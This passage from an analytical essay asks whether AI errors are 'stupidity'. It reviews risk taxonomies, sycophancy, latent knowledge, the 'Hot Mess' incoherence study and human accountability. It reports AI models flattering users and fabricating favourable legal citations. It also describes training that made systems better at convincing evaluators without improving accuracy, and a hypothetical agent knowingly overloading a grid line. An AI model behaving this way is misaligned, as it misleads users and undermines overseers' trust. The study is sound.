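Formal risk classifications make a similar distinction without using the word "stupidity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include "reliability challenges", such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice.

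*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts AI risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In this scheme, a system makes a mistake if it causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid may overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew this and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's wishes, that would be misalignment.

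The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and labels each by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release.

| Scheme | A person intends the harm | The system makes an error | The system pursues a goal that nobody wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (loss of control) |
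| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Mistake | Misalignment |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | Usually AI, intentional |

A single event can fall into several groups. When a lawyer files a case that an AI invented, the Safety Report would class the invention as a malfunction and the lawyer's overreliance, which it calls "automation bias", as a systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues also name false information as a possible result of misalignment, so the same false sentence could come from a simple error or from a wrong goal.

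How a failure is classified affects how much attention it gets. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, partly because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most serious mistakes. That may be too optimistic for today's language models. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

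### Bullshit, weirdness and jagged ability

*ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, describes chatbot output as "bullshit" rather than hallucination or lies. Harry Frankfurt used the term for speech that shows no concern for the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to write convincing text.

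The description fits a base model, which learns only to match the probabilities of text, better than it fits later products. Developers now train models to abstain, and researchers at Anthropic found features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. Without an internal signal related to the truth, a model could abstain at the right moments only by chance.

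In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that strangeness, rather than number or severity, sets AI errors apart. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to being bad at calculus. A language model, they write, may be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident either way. People developed proofreading, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts to catch human mistakes, so these checks may miss AI errors.

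The point about confidence has held up better than the claim that errors don't cluster. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors about rare facts, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots gave old deadlines after voting rules had changed. These patterns are less obvious than a person's weakness in calculus, but a tester can find them.

Schneier and Sanders add that people share some of the models' strange behavior. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and pollsters have long known that they can alter a person's answer too.

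The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term "jagged intelligence" describes this unevenness better than "stupidity" does. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size is irrelevant, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The models in the study did much worse on problems with such details added. A person who subtracted the five small kiwis would probably struggle with harder mathematics too, but a model that did so might not.

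### Why silly answers are poor evidence

The best-known examples of AI stupidity come from Google's AI Overviews, which in 2024 advised people to eat at least one small rock a day and to stick cheese to pizza with glue. The first tip came from a satirical article and the second from an old joke on Reddit. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) argues that researchers should stop citing such answers as failures.

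He argues that nobody who types "How many rocks should I eat?" after reading about the answer wants dietary advice. They want something funny to share, and a sensible reply would disappoint them. Google likewise said at the time that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread. The joke works only if the people sharing it pretend for a moment that someone might take the advice seriously.

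Sarkar thinks these examples take up space in papers and talks that should go to real harms, and make those harms look trivial by association. Systematic tests can find failures more rigorously than a collection of screenshots.

The argument is convincing for the question about eating rocks, but not for every question that looks silly. A letter-counting question can expose a real weakness even if the person asking already knows the answer, as *CharBench* showed with a set of such tasks. Sarkar also accepts that a less obvious error can mislead someone without the background to recognise it. Anyone can see that rocks are not food, but the man who replaced his table salt with bromide apparently did not know that it was poisonous. The errors that go viral as screenshots therefore tend to be the ones least likely to hurt anyone.

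### Do the errors favour anyone?

If incompetence causes these failures, the errors should favour nobody, the model should lack the right answer, and errors should become rarer as models improve. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, conflicts with the first expectation.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, which reduced one model's accuracy by as much as 27%. The researchers also examined the human ratings that developers use in post-training. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one, so training on those ratings can teach a model to agree with users.

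The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. They class this as goal misspecification, in which the goal used in training is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. "Stupidity" is a poor name for this failure, because the systems learned what the training rewarded, which was not what their developers intended.

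The New York State Bar Association observes that legal fabrications by AI often favour the user. In a Kansas patent dispute, someone told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying a motion, with case law supporting a particular argument. ChatGPT cited a real case but falsely attributed favourable statements to it.

Court records make this tendency look stronger than it is, however. A lawyer who asks for precedents and receives ten invented ones, five for each side, will file only those that help the client. The fabrications in court filings would therefore favour the person filing them even if the chatbot's inventions were neutral. The Kansas prompt was also for a one-sided order, so a one-sided result is not surprising.

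Many errors please nobody, such as an outdated ballot deadline or the three wrong birthdays given to Kalai. The ISD's audit of voting information also showed that chatbots don't always agree with a false premise. But when errors do tell users what they want to hear, the developer may benefit too, even if nobody planned it, because people who like the answers are more likely to come back.

### Does the model lack the right answer?

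A model may invent a person's birthday because it has never seen the real one. In other cases, the model seems to have the answer but fails to give it. Kim and colleagues corrected most of two small models' errors just by rewording the questions.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for such knowledge inside three open models in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they took pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $b$, and measured how often a score $S$ ranked the correct one higher:

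$$K = P\big(S(a) > S(b)\big).$$

They calculated $K$ in two ways. The external score used only what a user could observe, such as the probability the model gave to each answer. The internal score came from a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activity. On average, the internal score showed 40% more knowledge than the external one. For some questions, the classifier ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

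This doesn't mean that the model was hiding the truth. The classifier only had to choose between answers that the researchers supplied, whereas the model had to come up with one. People can similarly fail to remember an actor's name but recognise it in a list. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so it may use information in the model's activity that the model does not use when it writes.

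The finding does rule out ignorance as a complete explanation. It also complicates DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment, which depends on whether the system knew what it was doing. If a classifier can find the right answer in a model's internal activity but the model never gives it, it is unclear whether the model "knew" the answer. A failure to retrieve stored information still looks more like incompetence than malice, since it serves no apparent purpose.

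### Do errors shrink as models improve?

Larger and newer models do better on many tests. Larger models were much better than small ones at recognising impossible programming tasks, and the newest models in one informal test almost never cited nonexistent sources. But accuracy and caution don't always improve together. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more wrong answers.

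"Stupidity" is a poor label for this kind of guessing, which is a sensible response to training that rewards it. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that their training rewards by mistake. Errors of this kind could therefore become more common as systems become more capable.

### "The Hot Mess of AI"

The remaining errors could be scattered or systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

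They asked models the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, such as a preference for one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, added up over all questions $i$:

$$\text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

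For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, the right answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Each of the model's answers is a similar list, with a 1 for the option it chose. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the error minus the squared bias.

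| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Each of the four options equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

(These are illustrative calculations. The paper's main results use a different measure of distance, but it reports the same pattern with squared distance.)

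Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. To test this, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since an attempt that has already gone wrong may take longer.

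Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

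The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would support the "stupidity" label, but critics have strongly disputed the conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary one, and that its results do not justify predictions about future systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiments do not settle the question.

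The objection to the definition is good. In the table, a model's "incoherence" rises from 50% to 80% when it improves from random guessing to being right 70% of the time, although most people would say its behaviour has become more orderly. A model can score high on this measure just because it usually, but not always, answers correctly.

A model can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. If it always dates a 1989 event to 1998, it may have learned the wrong date, and its error would count entirely as bias. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts that errors become less consistent with longer reasoning, but argues that the term "incoherence" groups together problems with different causes and remedies.

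Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training goal matched the intended one. They worry that where the two goals differ, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Sycophancy is one such case, so the study does not test one of the main objections to the label.

The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers, which would annoy a person but not a machine. Hägele and colleagues tested a similar method, averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at the same question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias did not change. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging eight attempts would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and the total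 error from 0.60 to 0.18. It would not reduce the error of the model that always picks the same wrong option. Averaging is also of little use when the first attempt does the harm, as when an agent deletes a database.

### Does the label excuse the people responsible?

The word "stupidity" can make a failure sound like a property of the machine, even though a person decided to release the machine or rely on it. A joke by Jon Christian, which Willison (2024) reposted, illustrates this with computer scientists who announce that they have invented "a virtual dumbass who is constantly wrong" and technology executives who reply, "let's add it to every product".

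In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Stupidity*, Bergstrom and West argue that the stupidity lies with the people who deploy the tools. They cite a New York City chatbot that advised landlords on how to defraud renters, and transcription software that providers used for millions of medical records although OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains". In their view, people make these mistakes because they overestimate what language models can do, want to cut costs and fear missing out. Given OpenAI's warning, the transcription software's limitations explain the false sentences it produced, but not the decision to use it for medical records.

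However, "human stupidity" may also be too kind a description. Bergstrom and West say that some companies replace support staff with AI to save money and don't care whether it works. That choice is selfish rather than stupid if the company saves money while wrong answers harm its customers.

Courts have mostly avoided this confusion, because lawyers have a duty to check their filings whatever tool they use. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case described by the New York State Bar Association, a newly qualified lawyer used the chatbot Grok for research and did not verify the results. "I was lazy," she told the court. She and two supervising lawyers had already attended a course on the ethics of AI. The judge needed no proof that they meant to deceive anyone before removing all three from the case and ordering them to give a copy of the decision to the judge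 in every other case they were handling.

The best defence of the label is that it affects how companies try to prevent harm. A company that thinks its main problem is malicious users will invest in filters and identity checks, which do nothing for an honest user who receives a wrong deadline. If it accepts that its product is unreliable, it has a reason to test the product before release, measure its errors and pay someone to check its output. New York's courts took a similar approach in a rule adopted in June 2026. The rule allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it, and includes a model rule that judges can adopt to require lawyers to check independently that their filings contain no fabricated material.

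Testing the model is not enough, though. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, stresses that reliability and safety are related but not the same. A transcription tool that occasionally invents a sentence may be acceptable for podcast subtitles but dangerous in a clinic.

Dennett warned about clueless machines, but he also wanted to hold their makers responsible. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes his later proposal that the law should treat systems that deliberately conceal their "gaps of incompetence" as fraudulent and send their creators to jail. He also wanted advertisements for software to list its known shortcomings, as those for medicines list side effects. Prosecutors would find deliberate concealment hard to prove, but the advertising rule would not require them to prove it.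 A company that sold a chatbot as a financial adviser would have to state how often its answers were wrong.
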